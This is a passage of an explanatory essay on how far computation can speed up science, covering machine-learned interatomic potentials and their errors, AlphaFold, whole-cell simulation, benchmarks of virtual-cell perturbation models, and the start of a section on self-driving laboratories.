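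Current potentials run at about this speed. The small ILMlip model takes 0.86 milliseconds per step for 10,000 copper atoms, so it can simulate a nanosecond in less than 15 minutes but would need 27 years to simulate a millisecond. Many proteins take a millisecond or longer to fold, and batteries age over years.

A simulation's atoms can be split across more chips, but its steps must still run one after another. Simulating fewer atoms does not help much either. The groups of a few hundred atoms took longer per step than the 10,000 copper atoms, partly because they left most of the chip idle. Running 64 small simulations together was 6.8 times faster than running them one after another, but this does not make a single long simulation finish sooner.

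Speeding up the network would also help only up to a point. In a simulation of 100,000 atoms, the small ILMlip model takes 4.1 of the 5.5 milliseconds in each step, and moving the atoms and other bookkeeping take the rest. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would make the simulation only about 3.9 times faster.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by running many short simulations in parallel. Suppose an atom hops to a neighbouring site at random, about once a millisecond. A thousand simulations of one microsecond each will show about one hop in total, and at 0.86 milliseconds per step they would all finish in ten days. This doesn't work for a process with several slow stages in a row, because hardly any of the short runs would get past the first stage.

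Researchers can also calculate the energy barrier B that the atom has to cross and estimate the rate of hopping from

rate ≈ ν · exp(−B / k_BT)

where ν is how often the atom tries to cross, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This replaces years of simulated time with a short calculation, but it requires an accurate barrier. At room temperature, a barrier only 0.06 eV too low makes the predicted rate ten times too fast.

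### Errors inherited from DFT

A potential that reproduced its training data perfectly would still have the errors that come from DFT's approximations, and whether those errors show up depends on the test. Matbench Discovery, the benchmark that developers watch most closely, measures how well models identify the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones, and it takes the correct answers from DFT. A model gets a high F1 score only if it flags most of the stable crystals and few unstable ones. The best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years, and the six sizes of ILMlip score between 0.75 and 0.91.

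Hänseroth and Dreßler also compared one of the middle sizes, which scores about 0.84 on crystals, with experiments. To find melting points, they simulated solid and liquid side by side at different temperatures and watched which one grew. The predicted melting points of seven metals and salts were off by 58 K on average. Copper melted at about 1,268 K instead of 1,358 K, while lithium chloride melted at a temperature 64 K too high. These results are respectable for universal potentials, and the method itself has an uncertainty of 18 to 86 K.

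The model did much worse on molten salts, predicting densities for molten alkali chlorides that were 11% to 18% too low. Part of this error comes from the training data, which used a version of DFT without dispersion, the weak attraction between atoms that arises from fluctuations in their electrons. That version is known to underestimate the density of such liquids. A chemist who chose the model by its crystal score would have had no warning of this error, because the crystal test includes no liquids and counts DFT results as correct.

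DFT databases also disagree with one another. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (October 2026) tested 14 universal potentials on 1.45 million ordered alloy structures, using energies from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. Before judging the models, they compared AFLOW with two other databases, Alexandria and OQMD, that use the same exchange–correlation functional. For a typical structure, the databases differed by 6 to 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The average difference was 16 to 30 meV per atom, because a few structures differed by far more.

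The best potential, eqV2, was already within that range. On the structures that AFLOW and Alexandria share, eqV2 differed from AFLOW by an average of 15.1 meV per atom, and Alexandria differed by 16.4. Comparison with AFLOW can therefore no longer show whether eqV2 or Alexandria is closer to the right answer, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that eqV2 is more accurate than DFT.

Hart and Pursley then checked whether the differences between models were real. In the ordinary test, each model first moves the atoms to where it predicts they will settle. eqV2 beat the next model, eSEN, by 7 meV per atom in this test, but it had hardly moved the atoms from AFLOW's positions, while the others had moved them farther. When Hart and Pursley scored every model at AFLOW's positions, eqV2's lead shrank to 0.4 meV.

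They also found 15,278 structures on which the models agreed closely with one another but were far from AFLOW. These looked like failures that all the models shared. Correcting for a constant offset for each chemical element left 10,861 such structures. Alexandria contained 3,794 of those, and its data supported the models on 3,151 and AFLOW on 643. It is not yet known whether the models or AFLOW are right about the other 7,067.

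Some of the models had trained on Alexandria, which could have biased the comparison. When Hart and Pursley repeated it with six older models, only one of which had trained on any Alexandria data, Alexandria still agreed with the models 80% of the time. For alloys like these, better reference data would probably help more than a better network. The study can't show how close any of the models are to measured energies, because all the databases use the same approximation.

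### Missing electrons

A learned potential gives only the energy and the forces, normally for electrons in their lowest-energy state. It cannot predict a material's band gap or colour, or what happens after the material absorbs light. To get these, a researcher has to take snapshots from the simulation and run DFT or a more accurate method on each.

Magnetism can be a problem too. Two pieces of iron with their atoms in the same places can have different energies if the atoms' magnetic moments point in different directions, but a potential based only on positions must give both the same energy. In the alloy study, though, no model had a larger average error on magnetic structures than on nonmagnetic ones. The DFT databases were also sometimes wrong about magnetism. Hart and Pursley confirmed 426 errors in Alexandria, and in 362 of them AFLOW's calculations had found a magnetic state that Alexandria's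 had missed.

The test covered only the lowest-energy magnetic state of each structure, which a network can learn to associate with the atoms' positions. When a magnet gets hot, its moments become disordered while its atoms stay close to the same sites, so these results provide little evidence about how well the models would work at high temperatures.

### Forces beyond the cutoff

Electric forces fade slowly with distance. Doubling the distance between two charges cuts the force to a quarter, but a shell of atoms twice as far away contains about four times as many atoms. In the middle of a uniform material, the forces from distant positive and negative charges mostly cancel, so ignoring atoms beyond a cutoff distance does little harm. At a surface, these forces may not cancel, so the cutoff may cause larger errors.

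Lengthening the cutoff slows the calculation. ILMlip normally uses a cutoff between 4 and 6 Å, depending on the element. In a timing test on copper, using 6 Å for every element took almost twice as long as the normal setting, and 9 Å took more than five times as long. Many potentials also give each atom a summary of its neighbours' surroundings. In ILMlip this doubles the range, but atoms further away still have no influence.

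In *False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Parker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found a case where the usual tests missed the consequences completely. They simulated 165 water molecules in a layer about 30 Å thick on a copper surface, and trained two versions of the same potential on the same DFT data. One version used only nearby atoms, while the other also gave the atoms electric charges and calculated the forces between all of them.

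The two versions had nearly equal force errors, 49 and 46 meV per Å, and identical energy errors. They also predicted almost the same density of water at every height above the copper. But water molecules are slightly positive on one side and negative on the other, and in the short-range simulation too many of them pointed the same way, which created a large voltage across the layer. Parker and colleagues ran DFT on snapshots from this simulation and found that the voltage had turned the water into an electrical conductor in about 26% of them. This hardly ever happened in a simulation run entirely with DFT, or in the long-range one.

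The problem gets worse as the layer gets thicker. Without long-range forces, molecules far apart turn independently, so their combined alignment grows like a random walk, with the square root of the number of molecules. In real water, a large alignment would take a lot of electrical energy, so the alignment stays small. Parker and colleagues improved the short-range version by letting information pass between atoms more times and by adding unusual structures to the training data. A small long-range model still did better, and the improved version failed on a thicker layer of water.

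How much the omission matters depends on what a chemist wants to know. Either version of the model would be good enough for finding where the water sits, but the short-range one would be useless for calculating how much charge the surface can store, which matters for batteries and for the copper catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into fuel.

Long-range corrections may also help with unfamiliar chemistry. Sanocki and Zavadlav (2025), in *Generalization of Long-Range Machine Learning Potentials in Complex Chemical Spaces*, tested them on porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks and on related molecules. They chose test structures unlike the training examples and found that potentials with the corrections made considerably better predictions for these structures. They also concluded that, for materials this varied, a model learns realistic charges only if its training data include charges.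 Parker and colleagues got the right behaviour from a model trained on energies and forces alone, but they needed it for only one system and gave the model a standard starting charge for each element.

### Energies that are too low

Many training sets consist mostly of crystals at rest. A potential trained on them tends to underestimate the energy of atoms in unusual positions, such as next to a missing atom or halfway through a hop. Researchers call this softening because the simulated material also deforms too easily. The alloy study measured softening in older models, with CHGNet predicting 0.48 times the AFLOW value for resistance to shearing, M3GNet 0.71 times and SevenNet-0 0.73 times.

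Developers have largely fixed this for ordinary crystals by adding distorted, high-energy structures to the training data. Four of the newer or better-trained models in the same study were within 3% of AFLOW. The problem remains for structures that the data still cover poorly. In *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential*, Tuzhykov, Soloviev and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of SevenNet, from a family of models trained on 250 million structures. They used coronene, a flake of 24 carbon atoms with hydrogen around the edge, and removed one or two carbon atoms to make 28 structures. The model gave a lower energy than DFT did for every one.

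The error depended on where the atoms were missing. For one missing atom, the average error ranged from 0.30 eV in the interior to 0.74 eV at the edge. For two missing atoms, it rose from 0.65 to 1.11 eV as more bonds to hydrogen were broken. For a defect in which two atoms rotate and every atom keeps its three neighbours, SevenNet and DFT differed by 0.013 eV on average. DFT's own errors probably add to these. In ordinary graphene, a more accurate method gives an energy for a missing atom about 1 eV higher than DFT does.

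In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) saw a similar pattern in zirconia, a ceramic. They tested 26 pretrained potentials on solid crystals, slabs, particles, thin necks between particles, and wires as narrow as one atom. The best model's largest force errors were in the necks and wires, where atoms have the fewest neighbours.

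Softening does the most harm to predictions of rates. Creed and colleagues cite tests in which barriers were wrong by about 0.74 eV although the error in the system's energy was only 0.008 eV. An average error over ordinary arrangements can hide errors in barriers, because a barrier depends on a few atoms in a rare position. In one of Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, a sulphur atom hopped across a gap in a sheet of molybdenum disulphide. DFT gave a barrier of 0.83 eV, but the path ILMlip calculated peaked at 0.35 eV. At room temperature, that difference would make the predicted rate of hopping about 100 million times too high.

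### Fine-tuning

The usual fix is fine-tuning, which means running some DFT on the material of interest and training the potential further on the results. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned their small model on six materials, using about 1,200 to 2,000 DFT structures for each. The training took 3 to 16 minutes and cut the force errors by a factor of 4 to 13. The sulphur barrier rose to 0.75 eV, so the predicted hop would be only about 20 times too fast. In a lithium–silicon alloy, lithium moved at a third of the correct speed before fine-tuning and within 6% of DFT's speed afterwards.

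Fine-tuning made one result worse, even though it cut the force error from 152 to 40 meV per Å. In a solution of potassium hydroxide, the original model had water spreading 8% too slowly, while the fine-tuned model had it spreading 55% too fast. A network trained from scratch on the same DFT structures had force errors as low as the fine-tuned model's, so with this much data, pretraining on the 100 million earlier structures did not make the forces more accurate.

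With less data, the choice of structures matters a great deal. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, studied a solvent containing dissolved cobalt and lithium, unlike anything their model had trained on. In one approach, they simulated the liquid with the original model, ran DFT on up to 50 snapshots and fine-tuned once. In the other, they fine-tuned after about every ten snapshots and used the improved model to generate the next snapshots.

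The original model's energy error was 21 meV per atom. One round of fine-tuning on 50 snapshots cut it to about 10, while two rounds on 21 snapshots in total cut it to 6. The difference comes from the model that produces the snapshots, because a soft potential visits the wrong arrangements of atoms, and DFT on those gives little information about the right ones. Models from the single-round approach also produced chemical reactions that do not exist. The test set had only 22 structures, but the gap between the two approaches was consistent.

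Fine-tuning a model for one situation can also make it less accurate in others. When Zanineli and colleagues fine-tuned on a single shape of zirconia, predictions for other shapes often got worse, whereas training on a mixture of shapes reduced errors across them. These fixes make a fast model dependable for one project, but they require more slow calculations, and the rounds of fine-tuning have to run in sequence.

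### Fewer particles and no time steps

Coarse-graining makes it possible to simulate longer stretches of time by treating several atoms as one particle, or bead. A common model of water replaces four molecules, or 12 atoms, with a single bead. Beads move more smoothly than atoms, so the steps can be about 20 femtoseconds long. With fewer particles and longer steps, the computer calculates 240 times fewer particle movements for the same stretch of simulated time. Simulating one millisecond takes 50 billion steps. If the computer needs a millisecond for each step, the simulation takes about 19 months, instead of 32 years when every atom is modeled.

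The ideal energy of the beads comes from averaging over everything the atoms inside them could be doing:

W(R) = −k_BT · ln Σ exp(−U(r) / k_BT)

The sum covers every arrangement r of the atoms that fits the bead positions R, and U is the energy of the atoms. If researchers knew W exactly, the beads would spend the right share of their time in each of their arrangements. But researchers have to approximate W, and it changes with temperature.

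Even an exact W would not give the right speeds. The missing atoms would have collided with the beads and slowed them down, so coarse-grained molecules usually move too fast. Different processes also speed up by different amounts. The beads cannot show chemical bonds breaking or the hydrogen bonds between individual water molecules. Creed and colleagues describe cell membrane models that leave out increasing amounts of detail. Some merge small groups of atoms, others drop the surrounding water and represent each protein with a few beads, and the coarsest leave out the membrane's own molecules.

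Microsoft's BioEmu, a machine-learning model, leaves out time. It takes a protein's sequence and generates shapes the protein could adopt, each about as often as it would occur in reality. It can produce thousands of independent shapes an hour on one chip, while an ordinary simulation might take months to get from one shape to another. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of ordinary simulations.

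BioEmu generates a protein's shapes in no order, so its output can't show how quickly the protein changes between them. Suppose it predicts that a protein is open 10% of the time and closed 90% of the time. This implies that an open protein closes at nine times the rate that a closed one opens, but the percentages would be the same whether it opened every microsecond or every minute. Similarly, two drugs can bind equally strongly even if one stays attached for a second and the other for a day, and that difference can affect how long each drug works. BioEmu also handles only single protein chains, without a drug attached.

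### Using rough models well

A model can safely leave out details that do not affect the answer. It can show whether a membrane bends without including individual water molecules, and short-range potentials reproduce most properties of ordinary liquid water. An error that is the same for every candidate also does not change their ranking. In the coronene study, the error was larger at the edge than in the interior, so SevenNet would make missing atoms at the edge look too favourable. It still ranked three edge rearrangements correctly.

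Screening can tolerate some error because slower checks follow, as in the earlier band-gap example. Tuzhykov and colleagues describe an earlier project that used a potential with a typical error of 0.4 to 0.8 eV to estimate the energy needed to remove an atom from each of 86,259 materials. With errors of that size, researchers can distinguish a material in which removal takes 2 eV from one in which it takes 6 eV, but not 2 eV from 2.3 eV.

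A better model shortens the list of candidates to check. For every 1,000 stable structures in the alloy benchmark, eqV2 selects about 1,030 candidates, of which 940 are stable according to AFLOW. CHGNet selects about 2,700, of which 840 are stable. A laboratory can tolerate CHGNet's false positives if each check is a DFT calculation, but they become expensive if each check means making the material, even with robots. Models are less reliable at picking the lowest-energy structure from several crystal structures with the same composition. eqV2 picked correctly 59% of the time and CHGNet 28%, compared with 8% for random guessing. Keeping each model's top few candidates instead of one would recover some of the misses.

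Researchers cannot judge from a low average error whether an omission is harmless. In the zirconia study, the models with the lowest energy and force errors were not always the best at predicting stiffness, vibrations or surface energy. It is safer to test the quantity that matters. Parker and colleagues found their conducting water by running DFT on snapshots from a long simulation, which takes far less computing than running the whole simulation with DFT. Checking snapshots cannot reveal events missing from the simulation, such as a reaction that the potential makes too difficult or one that takes longer than anybody can simulate. Chemists can find these only by experiment, or by first thinking of the particular event and then calculating it in detail.

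## Predicting proteins and cells by computer

Simulating every atom of a protein as it folds would often take decades of computing. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the finished shape without simulating the folding. It is the strongest case so far of prediction replacing measurement in biology, and researchers are now trying to repeat its success with whole cells.

### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

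A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain usually folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. To measure that shape, a laboratory has to make and purify the protein, then often crystallize it and record how the crystal scatters X-rays. The work can take months or years, and some proteins never form crystals.

AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close together. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns from known structures to predict the position of each atom, and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain.

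The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries. It held roughly 170,000 when DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold it entered in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which programs predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

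By 2021, after decades of work, laboratories had measured structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. A year later, DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins from many kinds of organisms, which laboratories would take around 14,000 years to measure at their recent pace. That figure is a poor measure of how much faster biology has become, because nobody would have measured most of those proteins. But a biologist who needs a particular structure can often look it up instead of taking a year to measure it.

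AlphaFold cannot confidently predict the positions of 42% of the amino acids in human proteins, which include many stretches that have no fixed shape. Even its confident predictions normally show one still structure. Many proteins work by moving, so researchers have built other models that generate a range of shapes. AlphaFold also does not account for temperature, acidity or the other molecules crowded into a cell. Its prediction may hardly change when a single mutation stops a protein from folding properly.

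AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. The user has to list the molecules, so the program doesn't predict which ones a protein will meet in the cell. It is less accurate when a drug and its binding site are unlike those in the training structures. It can also predict the wrong shape for a protein that has more than one. Some E3 ligases, a class of enzymes, stay open until a small molecule binds to them, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape whether or not the molecule was included in the input.

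### Why protein structure was a good target

The Protein Data Bank was unusually good training material. Its entries all record atomic positions in a common format, and journals generally require researchers to deposit a structure before publishing it. Measuring so many structures took an enormous amount of work, but researchers had already done it for their own purposes, so DeepMind did not have to wait for the data.

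Protein structure is also a stable target. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, note that a protein's sequence contains almost all the information that determines its structure, a rule known as Anfinsen's principle. No comparable code determines a cell's state. Biologists usually describe that state by counting the cell's RNA molecules, the working copies of its active genes, but it also depends on signals from other cells, the surroundings and what happens to proteins after the cell makes them. RNA counts from single cells are also noisy and vary from one batch of measurements to the next.

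Researchers could also check a predicted protein structure by comparing each atom's position with its measured position. CASP, which had been running since 1994, used structures not yet known outside the laboratories that measured them, so developers could not adjust their programs to fit the answers. Researchers still disagree, however, about what counts as a good prediction for cells.

### Simulating a minimal cell

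A mechanistic model can predict how a cell behaves without learning from examples of that behavior. Researchers list the molecules and reactions they know about and give each reaction a rate, and the computer calculates what the cell does. The most complete model so far covers JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes, about a tenth as many as *E. coli* has. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its whole life cycle in three dimensions, including metabolism, DNA copying, RNA and protein production, growth and division.

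No single method can simulate everything in a cell, as Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* explains. Small molecules such as sugars are plentiful, so ordinary rate equations describe them well. Messenger RNAs, which carry the instructions for making proteins, are so rare that chance matters. An earlier version of the model started with about 200 of them for 452 protein-coding genes, so at any moment most genes had none. The program therefore picks reactions for rare molecules like these at random, with the right probabilities. It tracks how larger molecules move through the cell on a three-dimensional grid and treats the chromosome as a jostling chain.

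The real cell takes 105 minutes to grow and divide. Each simulation took four to six days on two graphics chips, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), or 55 to 82 times as long. The team had already shortened the running time by giving the chromosome its own chip, because simulating DNA copying had nearly doubled it. The 50 simulations together used about 15,000 chip-hours. Simpler models can run about as fast as the cells they simulate. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes an earlier model of *Mycoplasma genitalium* that lacked such spatial detail and took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the bacterium needs to divide.

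Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that, on average, the simulated cell cycle came within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched the measured lifetimes of messenger RNAs and the number of ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. This is impressive for a system with thousands of kinds of molecule, but it isn't a prediction made from scratch, because Thornburg and Maytin's team used microscope images to constrain how the cell grew and refined the simulations against experiments.

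The model averages over the movements of individual atoms. Simulations with near-atomic detail exist for the same cell but cover only short stretches of its life. The model also omits polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read one messenger RNA at the same time, so it underestimates the amounts of some large proteins. Nobody knows how this bacterium separates its two new chromosomes, so the model uses an artificial force to push them apart, according to ScienceBlog.

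Missing facts are probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) described the earlier version in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. At the time, 87 of the 452 protein-coding genes had no clear function. The team took most reaction rates from related organisms and estimated the starting amounts of many small molecules from *E. coli*. Somebody has to measure facts like these because, as titotal argued, no physical law supplies them.

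Simulating one cycle of a human cell would take roughly 110 million chip-hours if computing time grew in proportion to both the cell's volume and the length of its cycle. This estimate assumes that the cell is 15 micrometres across and divides once a day, which gives it about 27,000 times the volume of JCVI-syn3A and a cycle about 14 times as long. A company with 100,000 chips could finish in about six and a half weeks if it could split the work perfectly among them, which would be expensive but conceivable. Finding the rates of all the reactions among the products of some 20,000 genes would take far longer with present methods.

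A simulation that runs slower than the cell can still be useful because it shows everything at once, while an experimenter can watch only a few kinds of molecule at a time. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, compares one run to hundreds of simultaneous experiments. But a run can reveal only the consequences of reactions already in the model. When the simulation doesn't match the real cell, biologists learn where their list of reactions is wrong or incomplete, and then have to return to the laboratory to correct it.

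### Learning from disabled genes

The other kind of model learns from experiments instead of a list of reactions. Biologists use CRISPR to switch off or boost a different gene in each of many cells, then count the RNA from thousands of genes in every cell. A "virtual cell" trained on these results is supposed to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. Such a model would be useful because the 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, too many for any laboratory to test.

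Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, already trained on RNA from up to millions of cells. The first test used data from experiments that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes for the remaining 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits.

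They compared the models with a formula that has nothing to learn:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is the logarithm of each gene's activity, so adding effects on y means multiplying effects on activity. If boosting A doubles a gene's activity and boosting B triples it, the formula predicts that boosting both will increase it sixfold. The error was the distance between prediction and measurement over the 1,000 most active genes, √Σ(ŷ − y)². All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula.

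The formula can never predict an interaction, meaning a pair of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are what biologists would most like to know about, though they were rare in this dataset, at 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. None of the models predicted interactions better than a baseline that assumed the pair had no effect at all. The models seldom predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

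A second test asked about single genes missing from the training data, using three datasets from K562 cells and a line of retinal cells. One baseline predicted the average activity across all the training perturbations, whichever gene was involved. Another was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where each row of G describes a gene whose activity is measured, each row of P describes a gene that somebody switches off, b is the average activity, and the fitted matrix W links the two descriptions. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

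Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so careless use is an unlikely explanation. They used only four datasets, but other groups reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at the drug company Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple baseline beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

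The linear model with P taken from perturbations in a different cell line performed best in the second test. Gene descriptions that foundation models had learned from atlases, which are large catalogues of undisturbed cells, added little. This makes sense if atlases mostly show which genes are active together and seldom show what happens when a gene stops working.

Training on cell atlases may not add much even for easier tasks. Souza and Mehta used linear methods to sort cells by type and to tell infected cells from healthy ones. These methods matched or nearly matched the best results, and they beat foundation models on cell types and species missing from the training data. The tasks involve recognising a cell's present state, so they don't test whether a model can predict a change. Souza and Mehta also didn't fine-tune the foundation models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

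### A high score for a wrong answer

Developers had reported very good scores for some of these models, partly because they often calculated the correlation between predicted and measured activity across all genes. Switching off one gene hardly changes the activity of most others, so genes that were very active before usually still are. A model can therefore score well by describing an undisturbed cell.

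Suppose a cell has five genes, and switching off one of them raises the activity of gene A and lowers that of gene B by the same amount. A model predicts that A falls and B rises.

| Gene | Before | Measured after | Predicted after | Measured change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

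The correlation between measured and predicted activity after the change is 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between measured and predicted changes in activity is −1, the worst possible. Predicting no change at all would have given a correlation of 0.99 for activity. When thousands of genes stay the same, the overall correlation can be even more misleading.

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) found this in real data. GEARS, a widely used deep model, predicted the effects of switching off 509 genes that were absent from its training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with overall gene activity, but only 0.076 with the change in activity. Predicting the same average change for every switched-off gene scored 0.267 on the change. Limited computer memory meant Gao trained GEARS on only 30 cells per condition, so training on more cells might have improved its results. The gap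 was much smaller in a dataset of boosted genes, where the effects are stronger and GEARS scored about 0.55 on the change.

Measuring the change is an improvement, but it does not guarantee that a model identifies the most affected genes. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, on data from seven studies. In one test, the models predicted how immune cells from a new donor would respond to interferon, a protein that signals infection. For all nine models, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation above 0.9. But only about 35% of the genes in each model's predicted top 50 were among the 50 most affected in the measurements. Every donor's cells respond in broadly the same way, so a model can learn the general pattern and still miss most of the genes that respond most strongly.

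Getting 17 or 18 of 50 genes right is still much better than chance. If the measurements covered 2,000 genes, as in VCBench's standard panels, two random lists of 50 would share about one gene. But the baselines did about as well as the models, which is a problem for developers of complex models.

Predictions for new pairs of genes were worse. Even when both genes had appeared separately in the training data, every model matched fewer than 20% of the top 50. For drugs unlike those in training, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of affected genes, but their predicted changes were on average less than 30% of the measured size. A simple additive model got the average size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time. A drug developer would need both direction and size, because a slight fall in a gene's activity and a near shutdown could have very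 different consequences.

### Better measures and more data

Some researchers think these benchmarks understate what deep learning can do. Mao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Miller and colleagues in *Nature Biotechnology*, which found that deep models can beat baselines when the measures are properly calibrated. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, mentions several such results and describes the question as unsettled. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (July 2026), compared six foundation models and found that none was best across tasks. Models that represent genes by written descriptions were competitive on some measures of response to perturbation.

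A model can also do badly because its developers trained it for the wrong goal. GEARS is trained to reproduce overall activity, which rewards it for describing the undisturbed cell. When Gao trained it to match the change in activity as well, its score rose from 0.076 to 0.179. Correcting for the size of the strongest responses and using data from similar known perturbations raised the score to 0.261, only about equal to the average-change baseline. Other developers who trained their models to match the change report scores of 0.61 to 0.75. Gao attributes these higher scores to the training goal, but the same kind of goal achieved far less in Gao's own experiments, so differences in the data, the choice of test genes or the scoring method probably account for much of the remaining gap.

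Gao's most encouraging result, a score of 0.592, came from a method that could not work in practice because it needed the true answer. It used that answer to find the known perturbations most similar to the new one, then averaged their measured effects. The score shows that the existing data contain much more useful information than GEARS extracted. A better model would have to identify which genes behave alike without using the answer.

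Choosing a better training goal also involves a trade-off. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to match the whole range of activity among cells, instead of each value, got the direction of change right 88% of the time, up from 79%, but the share of top genes it identified fell from 14% to 4%. The right measure depends on whether a researcher wants to know which genes respond or how known ones will respond.

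The hope that more data will solve the problem comes partly from AlphaFold. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' results also support it, since training on other perturbations helped. But perturbation data are far less uniform than protein structures. Mao and colleagues trained models with and without one extra dataset from the same cell line, K562, then tested them on a separate large study. One dataset improved all six measures on average, and another, from the same research group, made all six worse. Using four times as many cells from the same studies raised the correlation for the change (from 0.122 to 0.154) when they first adjusted for differences between the laboratories, but barely raised it when they simply pooled the data.

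Larger collections now exist. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, contains 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines and covers 379 drugs at up to three doses each. By comparison, the largest drug set in VCBench has 188 compounds, tested in three lines. So far, simple methods have also benefited from broader data. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) reports that a linear model called COMPASS beat GEARS, scGPT and State, a deep model trained on many kinds of cell, at predicting effects in new cell lines. COMPASS splits each effect into a general stress response, which differs between cell lines, and a part specific to the gene, which it assumes is the same everywhere. The paper's own linear model, BiPert, relaxes that assumption and beat the existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

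These results don't show that cells are too complicated to predict. The linear models have some predictive power, and they may be outperforming flexible models because a flexible model tends to learn the noise in a small, noisy dataset. AlphaFold's predecessors were also mediocre for decades. General AI systems might help by drawing on what biologists have written about each gene, although Gao cites a study in which language models that reasoned about perturbations did worse than a list of how often each gene responds.

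### What a good prediction would save

The time a virtual cell could save depends on how long the experiment it replaces takes. Each protein structure used to be a separate project that could last years, whereas one perturbation screen can cover thousands of genes. For two of the datasets in VCBench, biologists examined the cells 7 and 13 days after the perturbation, and testing ten times as many genes would not have lengthened that wait. A perfect prediction would therefore save the cost of the screen, a week or two of waiting, and the time for preparation and sequencing. That would be a modest gain in the 72-month projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, unless the researchers needed many screens in sequence.

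The gain could be much larger for experiments that a laboratory can't do at all, such as testing most of the 200 million gene pairs or working with cells that are hard to obtain or grow. Sharma and Zelezniak's few-shot version of BiPert starts from the average effect of each gene in well-studied cell lines and adjusts it for a new line using as few as ten perturbations measured in that line. If its predictions were accurate enough, biologists could measure the effects of switching off ten genes in a scarce type of cell and calculate the effects for thousands. The method works only for genes that have already been switched off in other cells, so biologists would still need to do those first experiments.

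Researchers would also have to know when to trust a model's predictions. AlphaFold's confidence scores serve this purpose for proteins. For cells, Mao and colleagues found that dissimilarity from the training data gives some warning of poor predictions. On test cell lines that differed more from those in training, the models' lists of the most affected genes matched the measured lists 21% less well, though the correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3%.

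VCBench mostly covers cells that have settled after a change and does not systematically test how responses vary with time or dose. A drug's effect on a patient depends on both, and also on other organs, which models of a single cell do not include.

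## How far laboratory experiments can be made faster

Computer models replace some experiments, but laboratories still have to run the rest. Laboratories can save time by choosing experiments better and so needing fewer, by running more of them at once, or by making each one shorter.

A chemist who runs 60 week-long tests one after another needs 60 weeks. The work would take ten weeks if choosing tests better meant that only ten were needed, if the laboratory ran all 60 in batches of six, or if each test took 28 hours. But these gains don't always multiply. A laboratory with room for all 60 tests could finish them in a week without choosing among them. Choosing better still saves materials and labour in that case, but it saves time only if the laboratory can't run every test in parallel.

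### One round in a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The idea is older than today's AI. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) described a robot called Adam that had identified 12 yeast genes responsible for particular chemical reactions.

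Many of these laboratories now use a method called Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any setting that nobody has tried, the model gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. A common rule is to pick the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, y*:

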